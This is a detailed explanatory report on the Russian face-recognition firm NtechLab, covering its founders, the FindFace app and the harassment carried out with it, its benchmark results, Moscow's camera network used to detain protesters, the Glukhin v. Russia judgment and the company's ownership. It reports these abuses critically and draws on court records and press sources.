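# The founders and executives of NtechLab and Moscow's facial recognition network

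## The founders and the FindFace app, 2015 to 2018

NtechLab is a Russian company that makes face recognition software. The programmer Artem Kukharenko and the businessman Alexander Kabakov founded it in Moscow in 2015. It became known abroad a year later through FindFace, an app that let anyone photograph a stranger and find that person's page on VK (VKontakte), Russia's most popular social network. The app's public search closed in 2018. By then the company was selling face search to cities, police and businesses. Moscow and dozens of Russian regions came to use its software on their street cameras. The state defence corporation Rostec became a part-owner in 2018, and the European Union later imposed human rights sanctions on NtechLab. Moscow's camera network also runs other firms' software, so what is true of the network may not be true of NtechLab.

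### The founders and their titles

Daniil Turovsky described Kukharenko's early career in *The end of privacy*, a July 2016 report for the news site Meduza. Kukharenko won a national school olympiad in information technology in 2006 and went on to Moscow State University. A course there led him to a laboratory for computer vision, the branch of programming that extracts information from images. In 2012 he co-wrote a paper on telling a person's sex from a photograph. He did not work on faces for the next three years. He wrote software that sorted objects in video for a laboratory at Purdue University in Indiana, then worked on neural networks at Samsung's Russian division.

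NtechLab grew out of a holiday project. In the first days of 2015, Kukharenko and his girlfriend labeled 150 photographs of dogs. He trained a neural network on them and released Magic Dog, an Android app that identified a dog's breed from a picture. Users downloaded it about 10,000 times and left some grumpy reviews, one of which suggested extending it to people. That spring he showed the app to Typhon Digital Development, a small Moscow venture fund. Kukharenko had dozens of uses for neural networks in mind, but the new company chose face recognition. It started with three programmers and four servers. In mid-2016 it still had fewer than ten employees, and Kukharenko held a quarter of the shares.

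Kabakov's role is less clear. Turovsky calls him the company's investor, while The Interpreter's *New Russian Facial-Recognition Tech May Fight Crime* describes him as a co-founder whom Kukharenko brought in. Splinter's *The Russian face recognition company that could end public anonymity* calls him the founder who handles the business, and The Washington Times (2016) calls him the marketing chief. These descriptions are compatible, since Kukharenko built the algorithm and Kabakov found buyers for it.

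Sources conflict on who was chief executive. Kukharenko ran the company first and, by the usual account, handed over to Mikhail Ivanov in August 2016. Two months later, *Facial Recognition as a Service for Businesses* (2016), published by NVIDIA, the chip maker whose processors the company used, quoted Kabakov as "cofounder and CEO". Ivanov was speaking as chief executive by June 2017, in Biometric Update's *NTechLab facial recognition solution finds applications in retail, public safety*. In April 2019, the same trade site's *NtechLab reaches leaderboard in less constrained categories of NIST facial recognition test* introduced Kukharenko as founder and head of the neural networks laboratory. A month later, its *Russian biometrics executives discuss Moscow surveillance system* called him chief executive, and by June 2019 Alex Minin held the title. The most likely sequence is Kukharenko,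 Ivanov, Minin, and the titles given to Kabakov in 2016 and Kukharenko in 2019 were probably used loosely.

### How a face search works

Kukharenko told Turovsky that his team trained the network on millions of photographs sorted by person and labelled partly by machine. Such labelling also takes people doing piecework. In *Paid pennies to train tools of repression* (2024), the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found numerous training tasks for NtechLab on Toloka, a platform where gig workers do small jobs for pennies each.

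A neural network, a program with a vast number of adjustable settings, learns from these examples to turn a photograph of a face into a short list of numbers called a face template. Training adjusts the settings until two pictures of the same person produce nearly the same template and pictures of different people produce different ones. Nobody specifies which features the network should use. In 2016, NtechLab's template had about 80 numbers, and the company's own specialists did not know what many of them meant.

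Next the software goes through the whole collection of photographs and stores a template for each face, much as a web search engine builds an index of pages before anyone types a query. When a user uploads a new picture, the software computes its template and measures how far it lies from the stored ones. A common measure is straight-line distance, stretched from three dimensions to 80: for templates *x* and *y*,

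d(x, y) = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (x₈₀ − y₈₀)²]

A smaller distance means the faces are more alike, so the search lists the nearest matches first. According to SiliconANGLE (2016), FindFace showed the matching VK profile along with ten people of similar appearance, and the user could judge by eye.

Most people who pass a police camera are not on any watchlist (the database of wanted, missing or otherwise flagged people), but each of them will resemble someone on it more than the others. The operator therefore also has to set a threshold, and the software raises an alert only when the likeness passes it. A stricter threshold flags fewer strangers but misses more of the people the system should catch. False matches also increase with the size of the database, because a one-to-many search compares one face with every template in it. If the software confused two different people once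 in a thousand comparisons, searching a million templates would yield about a thousand false matches.

### Did NtechLab beat Google?

The company's early fame came from a contest about this problem of scale. Earlier tests had become too easy, with several programs scoring near 100% on a set of 13,000 photographs. In *The MegaFace Benchmark*, Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, Seitz and colleagues (2015) had programs search for a person among a million faces. They took the faces from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, added one photograph of a known person, and gave each program a different photograph of the same person to search with. The score was the share of searches in which the right picture came first.

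They ran this test twice, once with photographs of celebrities and once with photographs of the same people at different ages, in some cases more than 40 years apart. The results below are for a pool with a million other faces.

| Program | Training photographs | Celebrities, right answer first | Across ages, right answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| NtechLab, large model | 18.4 million | 73.30% | 52.71% |
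| Google FaceNet | over 500 million | 70.49% | 74.59% |
| FaceAll, Beijing (better of two on celebrities) | 839,000 | 64.80% | 25.02% |
| BareBonesFR | 365,000 | 59.36% | 12.31% |
| NtechLab, small model | 494,000 | 58.2% | 29.16% |
| 3DiVi | 240,000 | 33.70% | 15.77% |

NtechLab beat Google by just under three percentage points on the celebrity test but lost by almost 22 on the test of recognising people across ages. Turovsky reported both results with nearly the right percentages but described the celebrity test as a search among 100,000 photographs of people from one age group. The search was among a million photographs, and the test had nothing to do with age. The full celebrity collection contains 100,000 photographs, and the organisers used 80 people from it.

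NtechLab also faced fewer competitors than the publicity suggested. East-West Digital News' *Award-winning Russian face recognition technology used to harass young women* (2016) reported that the startup beat more than 100 competitors. More than 100 groups registered, but Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues had results from only five when the three-week deadline passed. Splinter reported that NtechLab maintained its accuracy in the next round and came fourth.

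Even so, matching Google on one test with less than a twentieth of the training photographs was a real achievement for a handful of programmers. The ranking did not measure whether the programs were fit for police work. The right person was always in the pool, so the programs were never tested on faces that had no match there. Even the winner put the wrong person first in more than a quarter of searches.

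A contest two years later came closer to that. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, paid for it, and the US standards institute NIST ran it. Grother, Ngan and colleagues (2017), in *The 2017 IARPA Face Recognition Prize Challenge (FRPC)*, report that NtechLab won $20,000 for verification, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. When set to wrongly accept one in a thousand pairs of different people, its program missed 22% of true pairs. The photographs were press pictures, made difficult by turned heads and hands over faces, and Grother and colleagues say the program was especially good with turned heads. They call that miss rate intolerably high for controlling access to a building.

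NtechLab won another $5,000 for speed. Its program searched 691,282 faces in about 590 microseconds on a single processor core, although preparing the index took almost 11 hours. The $25,000 prize for search accuracy, the only one NtechLab did not win, went to the Chinese firm Yitu. In that task, the one most like street surveillance, programs had to find a face cut from a video frame among the 691,282, with at most one false alarm per thousand searches. The Moscow Times' *Russian Tech Firm Wins U.S. Intelligence Prize Amid Hacking Fears* correctly reported that NtechLab won $25,000 in total, the same amount as Yitu's prize.

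NtechLab won $15,000 in 2019, as reported in Biometric Update's *NtechLab plans activity detection product after second place finish*, for detecting activities in video rather than recognizing faces. *Summary of the 2019 Activity Detection in Extended Videos Prize Challenge* (Lee, Fiscus and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest to spot 18 activities in security video, such as unloading a vehicle or talking on a phone. NtechLab had the least accurate program of the three finalists but took second place because a more accurate rival ran too slowly. All three did badly, with weighted miss rates of 89% to 93%. Minin still thought the technology could become a product, because cameras could use it to follow the actions of people whose faces they could not see.

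NtechLab stayed near the top in one-to-one face comparison. Biometric Update's *NtechLab scores highest biometric matching accuracy rates in three NIST test categories* reports that in NIST's 2021 test the company had the lowest error rate on visa photographs, border photographs and pairs with one of each. NIST found that software for searching a face database became 20 times better between 2014 and 2018, so the 2015 scores are a poor guide to what Moscow's cameras could do later.

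### FindFace

The idea for the app came from Maxim Perlin, who worked at an advertising agency called Blacklight. He approached Kukharenko in January 2016 and asked why nobody was selling the algorithm to the public. Kukharenko answered that the company was already in talks with law enforcement agencies. Perlin proposed a search app for VK, which let outside developers extract users' photographs, and Kukharenko, without much enthusiasm, agreed to license the algorithm for what Perlin called "annual payments of moderate size". Perlin's small team built the app and website, and NtechLab supplied the search engine. East-West Digital News reports that soon after the MegaFace result, Kukharenko was already naming a dating service and the identification of criminal suspects and crowds at sporting events as uses for the algorithm.

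FindFace opened on 18 February 2016 as a way to meet people. Perlin's launch post described photographing a pretty girl in a club and finding her name and interests, and added that the service "brings anonymity to an end". Thirty searches were free, and users could pay 149 roubles a month for up to 75. They could also pay 459 roubles to hide their own profiles from other people's searches.

By the end of June, Perlin counted more than 1.3 million downloads, although The Washington Times had reported 600,000 a week earlier. He also said the service could identify about 70% of VK's users. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition app being used to harass Russian adult film actresses* offers rough outside support for this claim, reporting that the photographer Yegor Tsvetkov easily found 60 to 70% of his subjects aged between 18 and 35.

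Sources disagree on how many photographs the service had indexed. Turovsky's report gives 3 million, while Kabakov, in a Guardian interview quoted by SiliconANGLE, spoke of "three million searches in a database of nearly 1bn photographs". Kabakov's figure is far more plausible, because VK had tens of millions of users and 3 million pictures could not have covered 70% of them. Perhaps someone mistook the number of searches for the number of photographs. The security firm Kaspersky tried the app and found that it searched only current and past profile pictures.

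In early April 2016 Tsvetkov, then 21, published "Your Face Is Big Data", a series meant as a warning. He photographed strangers on the St Petersburg metro without asking and used the app to match them to their VK pages. Global Voices' *Facial Recognition Service Becomes a Weapon Against Russian Porn Actresses* (2016) reports that three days after the press picked up the story, users of the anonymous forum Dvach began using the app against women in pornography and women who advertised on a prostitution website. They saved copies of the women's VK pages and wrote to the women's relatives and friends. VK banned the group that the harassers had set up there.

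Perlin said he could not stop people using the service like this, and offered to provide information to help find those responsible. But he must have known it could be used this way, because Turovsky reports that before the launch Perlin's team had tested the search on stills from Russian pornographic films and pictures from prostitution websites. Perlin told Turovsky that identifying porn actresses was "fun and kind of cool". That June a stranger used FindFace to identify a woman from a hidden-camera video shot in a café toilet, and contacted her. Her relative, a system administrator, went through hundreds of similar videos with a paid FindFace account to warn other victims.

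The founders preferred another story, about a fire in a St Petersburg apartment building. Two young men had apparently set it, and a camera in the lift had recorded their faces. In Turovsky's version, a resident ran the stills through FindFace, found the men's profiles and gave the information to the police. In an account quoted by Dormehl, a technology writer, someone posted the video on the forum Pikabu, where commenters suggested the app. In both versions, neighbours or strangers identified the men before the police were involved. NTechLab included the case in its slides for a 2016 presentation to NIST.

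### What the leaders said about privacy

All three men were open about their views. Kukharenko told Turovsky, "As a common man, I value safety over privacy." He expected the technology to change how people behave and make them think twice before posting about themselves. He told critics that the software only gathered what was already public. "We work like a search engine, like Google," he said.

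"We want to cover all cameras across the world with facial recognition," Kabakov said in a June 2016 interview reported by The Washington Times. He called FindFace an instrument and acknowledged that people with bad intentions could use it, but thought its benefits to society outweighed the harm. He also presented the app as a kind of warning to "be more careful with what you put online".

Perlin went furthest in dismissing privacy. "Privacy is overrated," he told Turovsky, adding that the secret services were welcome to read his conversations. The host of an Orthodox internet channel asked him what people could do if they did not want to be in a global database. He suggested they ask themselves why they didn't want to be in it and, when pressed, said they could pay for a premium account.

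Damir Gaynutdinov, a lawyer with the Russian human rights group Agora, argued that all of this was processing of personal data under Russian law, and that making a picture public did not make it free for any use. The legal position was not clear-cut, because VK's user agreement allowed the network to pass users' data to outside developers. Meduza's *FindFace, Lose Hope* (2016) explained that users could ask a website how it handled their data, demand that it delete the data, and go to court if it refused. It also called the 2006 data law outdated and doubted that the law could settle a case like FindFace.

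Gaynutdinov had the better of the argument, I think the facts of the app itself show, even if the statute was murky.

A search engine finds pages by their words, which people can choose, but FindFace searched from a photo that someone happened to take of a person's face. The passengers Tsvetkov photographed on the metro were only travelling. Kabakov's advice to be careful was also hard to follow because, as Kaspersky noted, VK users could not hide the album of profile pictures that the app searched. They could only delete old pictures.

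In 2017, however, Ivanov told an interviewer that society had to keep discussing where to apply face recognition. "We have to regulate how to use it in the future," he said, adding that the technology already existed.

### The end of the public service

NtechLab had been moving away from serving the public for some time. It had agreed to a trial on Moscow's city cameras in May 2016, and that autumn it launched FindFace.Pro, a paid service that let companies search their own collections of faces. Kabakov told Splinter that there were about 400 potential customers, an estimated 70% of them security companies.

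The public search closed in September 2018. Bellingcat's *Using the New Russian Facial Recognition Site SearchFace* (2019) quotes the stated reason, which was to provide "solutions tailored for government and business". This was a commercial reason, with no mention of the harassment of 2016, and the service had stayed open for more than two years after that harassment. The company kept FindFace as the brand name of its professional software.

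In February 2019 a site called SearchFace again let strangers search VK by face. Its three anonymous programmers told Meduza that they had no connection with FindFace. Meduza's *Creeped out by Facebook’s algorithms?* (2019) reports that SearchFace used half a billion VK photographs collected in the summer of 2018. When a Meduza journalist uploaded a picture of himself, the site found wedding photographs of him that he had never seen, on somebody else's locked account. A similar service, FindClone, later sold such searches to anyone, according to AlgorithmWatch's *War Crimes OSINT, Harassment, Doxxing Police and Protesters*.

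## NtechLab's software in Moscow's cameras and its use against protesters

### From a trial to the whole city

When NtechLab agreed to the Moscow trial in May 2016, the city had more than 100,000 cameras, most of them on the stairs and in the courtyards of apartment buildings. The city's Department of Information Technologies ran them and kept recordings for five days, about 20 million hours of video in all. The department's head, Artem Ermolaev, said police officers alone could not review that much footage, according to the Star Tribune. The newspaper named NtechLab as the designer of the city's face recognition.

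Kukharenko told Turovsky that the software would check passers-by against a database of criminals and missing people and warn a nearby officer of any match. In a July 2016 article, Turovsky predicted that the secret services would be able to use the software to identify demonstrators at opposition rallies.

The Bell's *Moscow is expanding its use of face recognition technology* reports that the mayor's office tested NtechLab's FindFace software on 1,500 cameras in 2017, and first used them on 12 June at protests led by the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. An anonymous blogger later published protesters' photographs and personal data, but The Bell gives no evidence that these came from the cameras. Mikhail Ivanov, then NtechLab's chief executive, told The Bell that the government did not ask the company to analyse data on protesters. He said that NtechLab made tools for finding people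 in video streams and databases, and that "none of these streams or databases belong to us".

Official figures for the size of the system are unreliable. In 2017, Moscow City Government's *Moscow has one of the world's largest CCTV systems with face recognition* announced that the whole network of over 160,000 cameras was connected to face recognition. *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, gives a figure of more than 3,000 for September 2017. In April 2019, the city's IT minister, Eduard Lysenko, put the number at only 1,500, with 105,000 planned by the end of the year, according to Biometric Update. The low figures are more believable because the city is unlikely to have planned in 2019 for fewer cameras than it already had.

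A two-month trial in 2017 led police to six people on the federal wanted list, Biometric Update reports. The Moscow Times (2019) reports that 1,000 courtyard cameras helped police catch 90 people in nearly two years. The newspaper also reports that the trials led to 152 detentions at "public events", a phrase that could cover football matches as well as rallies.

The 2018 football World Cup was the system's showcase. *Russia Is Building One of the World's Largest Facial Recognition Networks* (Light, 2019) gives the usual figure of more than 180 people detained and barred from matches across the eleven host cities. By Lysenko's count, which may cover only Moscow, the cameras caught 80 people, of whom 60 were fans with stadium bans, 12 were wanted criminals and eight were pickpockets.

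City-wide use followed in 2020. The city's contract with NtechLab had a starting price of 200 million roubles, about $3.1 million. Biometric Update reports that the company built the software from scratch for Moscow, to run on hundreds of thousands of cameras at once. By September 2020, according to the Strasbourg judgment, all of the city's roughly 175,000 cameras had live face recognition. *Surveillance of the population*, a page by the EU's asylum agency (EUAA), cites a 2024 report of about 230,000 cameras in Moscow, "with one third connected". That contradicts the judgment, unless the third refers to the million cameras across Russia mentioned in the same sentence.

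### What happens in an alert

The cameras send their video to the city's data centre. There, according to ICT.Moscow's *Face Recognition in the City Video Surveillance System*, a detector finds the faces in each frame. Recognition algorithms then turn each face into a template and compare it with the templates on the watchlist. If two templates are similar enough, the system alerts the police. During the World Cup, officers received these alerts on smartphones.

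The best record of the last step comes from the metro, which has its own system, Sfera ("Sphere"), run by the city's transport department. OVD-Info, an independent Russian group that records politically motivated detentions and gives legal help, published extracts from court decisions in *The stalker state* (2023). In one extract, two officers testified that at about 13:00 on 22 August 2022 a Sfera operator texted them that a woman on the Sfera list "for participation in a rally" had entered Novoperedelkino station. They asked her to leave her train, took her to the station's police room, checked her against a police database and wrote a report.

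In another extract, an officer received a signal at 19:44 on 30 September that a man resembling someone on the list was passing through a station entrance. Police stopped him on the platform at 19:46. He had been under surveillance since the afternoon of 21 September, the day Vladimir Putin announced a partial mobilisation for the war in Ukraine.

The number of people such a system wrongly flags depends on how many faces it scans. Suppose cameras scan a million people who are not wanted, and the software wrongly matches one in 1,000 of them to someone on the watchlist. Police would get about 1,000 false alerts. If 100 wanted people also walked past and the software caught all of them, only about 9% of the alerts would be right. An NtechLab representative told The Bell that its service identified people with 95% accuracy. That figure is of little use without the rate at which the software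 flags people who are not on the watchlist. A 5% false alert rate would mean 50,000 false alerts per million people.

### What Kukharenko said about the system

In spring 2019, when the city was about to choose its suppliers, Kukharenko told the state news agency RIA Novosti that face recognition would take security at public events to a "fundamentally new level". *Moscow to Weave AI Face Recognition into Its Urban Surveillance Net* (Bendett, 2019) summarises the interview in English. Kukharenko acknowledged that people had used FindFace to harass others, but said the benefits were "incomparably more than harm". He did not expect the city to monitor everyone. Searching for criminals was worth the money, he said, but "why store a photo of each person"? He said that only staff of the processing centre and the special services would have access, and that the images would not be kept after analysis.

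The city had already announced in 2017 that the system could retrace a suspect's movements by finding the same face in recordings from different cameras. To retrace movements from before a person became a suspect, the system must have kept everyone's pictures from that time. Alexey Tsessarsky, the head of a rival company, said in the same interview that the system saves faces for some time and that police search the accumulated history.

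Kukharenko's trust in the city's handling of data also proved misplaced. In 2020 Anna Kuznetsova, a 20-year-old volunteer for the digital rights group Roskomsvoboda, answered an advertisement offering access to Moscow's cameras. She paid 16,000 roubles, about $200, and sent a photograph of herself. The journalist Umberto Bacchi reports that two days later the seller sent her a list of the addresses where cameras had spotted her over the past month. The data came from 79 cameras and was right in 71% of cases, according to Human Rights Watch (2020). Roskomsvoboda's lawyers pointed out in court that city policy allowed storage for no more than two to five days (Human Rights Watch, 2021). Kukharenko could not have known of this sale in 2019, but there had been a warning in 2017, when the head of the Moscow police union said that two officers had lost their jobs for abusing access to the face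 recognition database.

The watchlist also included people who were not criminals. In August 2018 police stopped Mikhail Aksel, a 21-year-old activist in the opposition party The Other Russia, at Sportivnaya metro station. Light reports that they showed Aksel his profile on a screen. The profile listed no charges, case number or investigating officer, only a note that someone at the interior ministry's Centre for Combating Extremism had added him. The police let him go after a phone call.

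In July 2020, when much of Moscow was wearing masks because of the pandemic, Kukharenko told Biometric Update that the software could recognise people wearing them (*Focus face biometrics work on solving real-world problems, NtechLab Co-founder urges*). Earlier that year NtechLab had added silhouette recognition, which lets police follow a suspect from one camera to the next by body shape. Kukharenko also said that one graphics processor could now handle more than 100 cameras. At that rate, about 1,750 processors would cover all of Moscow.

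He compared public worry about face recognition to earlier worries about mobile phones and 5G, and expected "misconceptions" to fade as people learned how the technology worked. But Moscow's critics objected to how the police used it. Human Rights Watch's *Russian Activist Fights Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2019) reports that Alyona Popova, a women's rights activist whom police had detained at a peaceful protest in 2018, sued the city in October 2019 for processing people's biometric data without their written consent. A month earlier, the city had ordered $4 million worth of portable face recognition cameras for large public events, including demonstrations. The order went to a subsidiary of the conglomerate AFK Sistema, according to The Moscow Times (2019).

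### The evidence on protesters

Russian police had long detained some protesters days after a rally, but OVD-Info counted only 219 such cases across 39 regions in 2018, most of them isolated. The practice became widespread in 2020. In April 2021, Moscow police let a rally go ahead without mass arrests, then began visiting and detaining participants a few days later.

The largest study of what followed is by Reuters. Lena Masri's *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent* (March 2023) reports a review of more than 2,000 court cases, which found that cameras had played an important role in the arrests of hundreds of protesters, most of them in 2021. This is strong evidence that police used the cameras against protesters, but weaker evidence that they used face recognition. According to Reuters' *Court cases that used Russian surveillance as evidence*, most of the cases involving surveillance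 relied on footage from the city's IT department, and only "several" directly mention a face recognition algorithm. Others mention a comparison with passport photographs, which an officer could have made by eye. OVD-Info suspects that police leave the technology out of their reports because its legal status is unclear. About 90% of 153 appeals against guilty verdicts failed.

After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, police also began using preventive detention, stopping known critics before a possible protest without charging them. OVD-Info counted at least 141 people detained this way in 2022 with the help of face recognition. The dates support its view that these detentions were preventive, since 130 of the 141 fell on just four days. Reuters' *Preventive detentions using facial recognition in 2022* shows 37 on Victory Day (9 May), 43 on Russia's national day (12 June),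 41 on Flag Day (22 August) and nine on the day after the mobilisation announcement.

Masri interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in the metro, and all but one understood from officers that face recognition had flagged them. At least 14 said officials had mentioned Sfera. Police held them for between ten minutes and 18 hours and charged none of them. So many similar accounts are hard to explain without a watchlist of critics, though the interviews cannot establish how often the system picked out the wrong person.

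One of the 29 was Luba Krutenko, a 32-year-old architect with two earlier arrests for protesting. Police came to her home seven or eight times in March and April 2022 to warn her against rallies. When she stopped answering the door, an officer told her by phone that they could check the camera at her building's entrance to see whether she was in. When she returned from a holiday in northern Russia on 6 May, police were waiting on the platform outside her carriage. They could have known where to wait without using a camera, since Russian long-distance train tickets carry the passenger's name and carriage number.

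Police almost certainly used facial recognition to detain her three days later, on Victory Day. Two officers approached her just after she entered the metro, said the camera at the payment gate had recognised her, and told her she was on a wanted list. At the police station, another officer told her that an anti-war protest was planned in the city centre and that she was on a list of people to keep away from it. They released her after about three hours. She left Russia that September.

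By August 2023 OVD-Info knew of at least 595 cases of face recognition used against dissenters, including the 141. *Kremlin Leaks* (Carlson, Laine and colleagues, 2024) reports that the group found 19 more after Navalny's funeral in March 2024. These are minimum figures because they include only cases the group learned of. More recently, police have used face recognition against young men who challenge their conscription in court. The Moscow Times' *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Conscription* (2025) cites the head of a rights group representing a 19-year-old, who said police stopped him in the metro in October 2025 and took him to a conscription centre, where about 20 others were reportedly in the same position.

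### Glukhin v. Russia

The European Court of Human Rights examined one such case. On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison for peaceful protests. Police found pictures of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel, which did not name him, and identified him in less than two days. On 30 August they arrested him at a metro station. A Moscow court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283, for failing to give notice of a solo demonstration with a "quickly (de)assembled object", meaning the cardboard figure.

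Glukhin could not prove that police had used face recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record its use, but he said that officers had told him they used it. The judges accepted his account partly because nothing else explained how police had identified him so fast, and because the government did not answer the court's direct question about it. The government also defended the arrest by relying on a decree that provided for cameras in the metro to identify "target persons", which the judges read as an implicit admission.

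The arrest remains partly unexplained, because a live camera can pick a man out only if his template is on a list, and the government told the court that Glukhin was not on any list of wanted people. Police may have had a separate list, or they may have added him informally, as the anti-extremism officer had done with Aksel a year earlier.

On 4 July 2023 the court ruled unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and free expression. The judges accepted that the police had some basis in Russian law, but strongly doubted the quality of that law. It set no limits on when police could use face recognition or on whom, and the government pointed to no safeguards. The judges decided the case on proportionality, holding that live face recognition needs the strongest justification and that Glukhin's offence was minor and his protest peaceful. They said they were not deciding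 whether police may use face recognition in general.

The court awarded him €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs. Russia had left the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022 and refuses to carry out such rulings, though it remains bound by it for events before that date. By the end of 2022, OVD-Info had helped detainees file 18 lawsuits over Sfera in Russian courts. As of August 2023, every first-instance court known to have ruled had found the detention lawful.

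### How much of this was NtechLab's software?

For years, until 2022, NtechLab was the only publicly known supplier of Moscow's face recognition. That year a company under the mayor's office published four maintenance contracts worth close to 800 million roubles. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *BBC Russian Service uncovers algorithms used in Moscow's facial recognition system* reports that the contracts named four products: NtechLab's FindFace, VisionLabs' Luna Platform, Tevian's FaceSDK and Kipod, from the Belarusian-linked firm Synesis. The city's IT department said that all four process every video stream at the same time, and a formula combines their results.

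This makes it impossible to credit or blame one supplier for a particular match on the city's cameras, but NtechLab's software helped process every match while that arrangement lasted. The city has not published the formula, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight each product carries or how many matches the other three would have made without NtechLab.

The metro is a different matter. A city news release in 2021 named Tevian, NtechLab and VisionLabs as its suppliers, but NtechLab told Masri that as of 2022 the metro no longer used its software. The transport department said in December 2022 that Sfera used VisionLabs technology. VisionLabs, for its part, said it knew of no use of its product in the metro beyond the Face Pay fare system. The link to NtechLab therefore varies from case to case:

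| Case | Cameras | Known link to NtechLab |
|---|---|---|
| Navalny protests, June 2017 | City | The Bell names FindFace |
| Aksel, August 2018 | Metro | None established |
| Glukhin, August 2019 | Metro | The judgment names no supplier |
| Court cases, mostly 2021 | Mostly city | Its software ran on the network, but few files mention face recognition |
| Preventive detentions, 2022 | Metro | NtechLab says the metro had stopped using its software |

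The 141 preventive detentions are the clearest evidence of repression by face recognition, but they are weak evidence against NtechLab if its statement about the metro is true. The evidence against it is stronger for 2021. That January, Vladimir Zalishchak, a local politician, attended a demonstration for Navalny, where he saw minivans fitted with cameras. Carlson and colleagues report that a week later police took him off a metro train and told him the face recognition system had flagged him. He got 15 days in jail. NtechLab was then one of the metro's three named suppliers.

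NtechLab's broader defence is that customers run the software themselves and that it has no access to their data or video. The claim about access is plausible. Kukharenko said in 2020 that clients could install the software on their own servers and run it without an internet connection, and promoted this as a privacy feature. This arrangement also meant that NtechLab could not see whom the police put on the watchlist. The company declined to tell Masri about its other work in Moscow, citing a non-disclosure agreement.

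Seven human rights lawyers told Masri that using face recognition against protesters in Moscow probably violated human rights. One of them, Klara Polackova Van der Ploeg of the University of Nottingham, said companies should find out how their products are used and use their leverage to prevent abuse. She was apparently speaking of Nvidia and Intel, the American firms whose chips the developers used, but her argument applies more strongly to NtechLab, which sold the face search itself. NtechLab could have learned how its software was being used without access to police servers, because by the end of 2019 the press had reported the test at Navalny's protests, Popova's lawsuit and Aksel's detention. The company added silhouette tracking in 2020.

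## The owners of NtechLab and the founders' departure

### Investors from 2017 to 2020

While the press was reporting those cases, Kukharenko and Kabakov shared ownership of NtechLab with several outside investors, including an arm of the Russian state. An early funding round in May 2017 raised $1.5 million for a minority stake, according to RUSSOFT's *Russian tycoon and telecom executive back "better-than-Google" face recognition* (2017). Impulse VC, a venture fund with reported ties to the billionaire Roman Abramovich, led the round, and Alexander Povorotov, an executive at the mobile operator Tele2 Russia, also invested privately. NtechLab had found security customers before it had any state shareholder. By then, RUSSOFT reports, it was already offering its software to police, military and intelligence services in several Middle Eastern and Asian countries.

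The following March, Rostec's investment subsidiary, RT-Business Development, bought 12.5% of NtechLab plus one share (Rostec, 2018). NDF, a fund belonging to the businessman Ruben Vardanyan, took 25% plus one share. The price remained secret, according to Armenpress' *Tycoon Ruben Vardanyan's investment fund acquires shares in Russian artificial intelligence enterprise*.

A subheading in Rostec's announcement wrongly said that it had "acquired the control over NtechLab". Rostec had bought only an eighth of the shares, and the same announcement said the founders remained the major shareholders and would run the company. The two buyers together held just over 37.5%, which left a little under 62.5% for the founders, Impulse VC and any other shareholders. Kukharenko had owned a quarter in mid-2016, but his share may have shrunk with each funding round, so it is unclear whether the two founders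 together still held a majority. Vardanyan's fund had a more useful stake than Rostec, because its quarter plus one share was enough to block steps such as rewriting the company's charter. Those steps need three quarters of the votes under both Russian and Cypriot company law.

Rostec's main contribution was access to customers. *Russia's Quest for Digital Competitiveness* (Indukaev, 2021), a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, cites a December 2019 interview in which NtechLab's chief executive, presumably Minin, called the 2018 investment "smart" money. NDF had contacts among banks and retailers, and Rostec helped develop and sell products for public bodies. The interview's headline quoted the chief executive as saying that the concept of privacy should be left in the 20th century.

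Carlson and colleagues report that Rostec, a part-owner of NtechLab, announced in April 2019 that the company's face recognition would serve "the needs of the armed forces and special forces". They name no resulting military contract, and people familiar with the company's internal discussions have said that staff refused to sell to the military. Still, the founders must have known after the announcement that Rostec wanted the army as a customer.

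The next investors were state funds. On 23 September 2020, Sovereign Wealth Fund Institute's *RDIF and ME SWFs Invest in NtechLab* reported that the Russian Direct Investment Fund (RDIF), a Russian state fund, and a group of Middle Eastern state funds had completed an investment of more than 1 billion roubles. bne IntelliNews puts this at about $13 million and names Abu Dhabi's Mubadala as RDIF's partner. Biometric Update's *NtechLab raises $15M and Percepta Labs gets $1M* gives $15 million, citing Forbes, and adds that NtechLab declined to name its Middle Eastern investor. The figures probably differ because the investment was more than 1 billion roubles, while $13 million is roughly the value of 1 billion roubles at the time.

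NtechLab had broken even in 2019 on revenue of $8 million, three times the previous year's. The new money was for growth, including sales in the Middle East, Southeast Asia and Latin America, offices abroad, and further tests of software for detecting aggression on video.

### The holding company in Cyprus

Investors held their shares through N-Tech.Lab Ltd, a company in Cyprus that owned the Russian operating firm. In 2024 Carlson and colleagues reported that the Cypriot registry listed eight shareholders. They named six but did not give the size of any stake.

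| Shareholder | Who is behind it |
|---|---|
| Investco | Alexander Nazarov, who ran Rostec's investment arm until December 2022 |
| ND Blue | A fund connected to Ruben Vardanyan |
| Thirty Seventh Investment Company | The government of Abu Dhabi |
| Ayar International Investments Company | A Saudi fund active in other Russian projects |
| Aton Investment Fund | Associated with an investment company in the United Arab Emirates; final owners unclear |
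| Perun Overseas Ltd | A British Virgin Islands company; owners unclear |

Abu Dhabi's Mubadala suspended its investment activity in Russia in spring 2022, according to bne IntelliNews' *Western tech majors have tested or used controversial Russian face recognition technology*, but it evidently kept its existing stake in NtechLab after that.

Rostec is not among the six. Its closest visible link is Nazarov, who ran the Rostec investment arm that bought the 2018 stake. Interfax's *Holding company of video analytics developer NtechLab redomiciled to Russia* (2025) reports that at the end of 2024 Nazarov was the beneficial owner of more than 25% of the Russian operating firm, at least twice what Rostec bought. If he took over Rostec's shares, he must also have acquired others. The founders' shares are an obvious candidate, but this is a guess. It is also unclear whether Nazarov holds the stake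 for himself or for Rostec.

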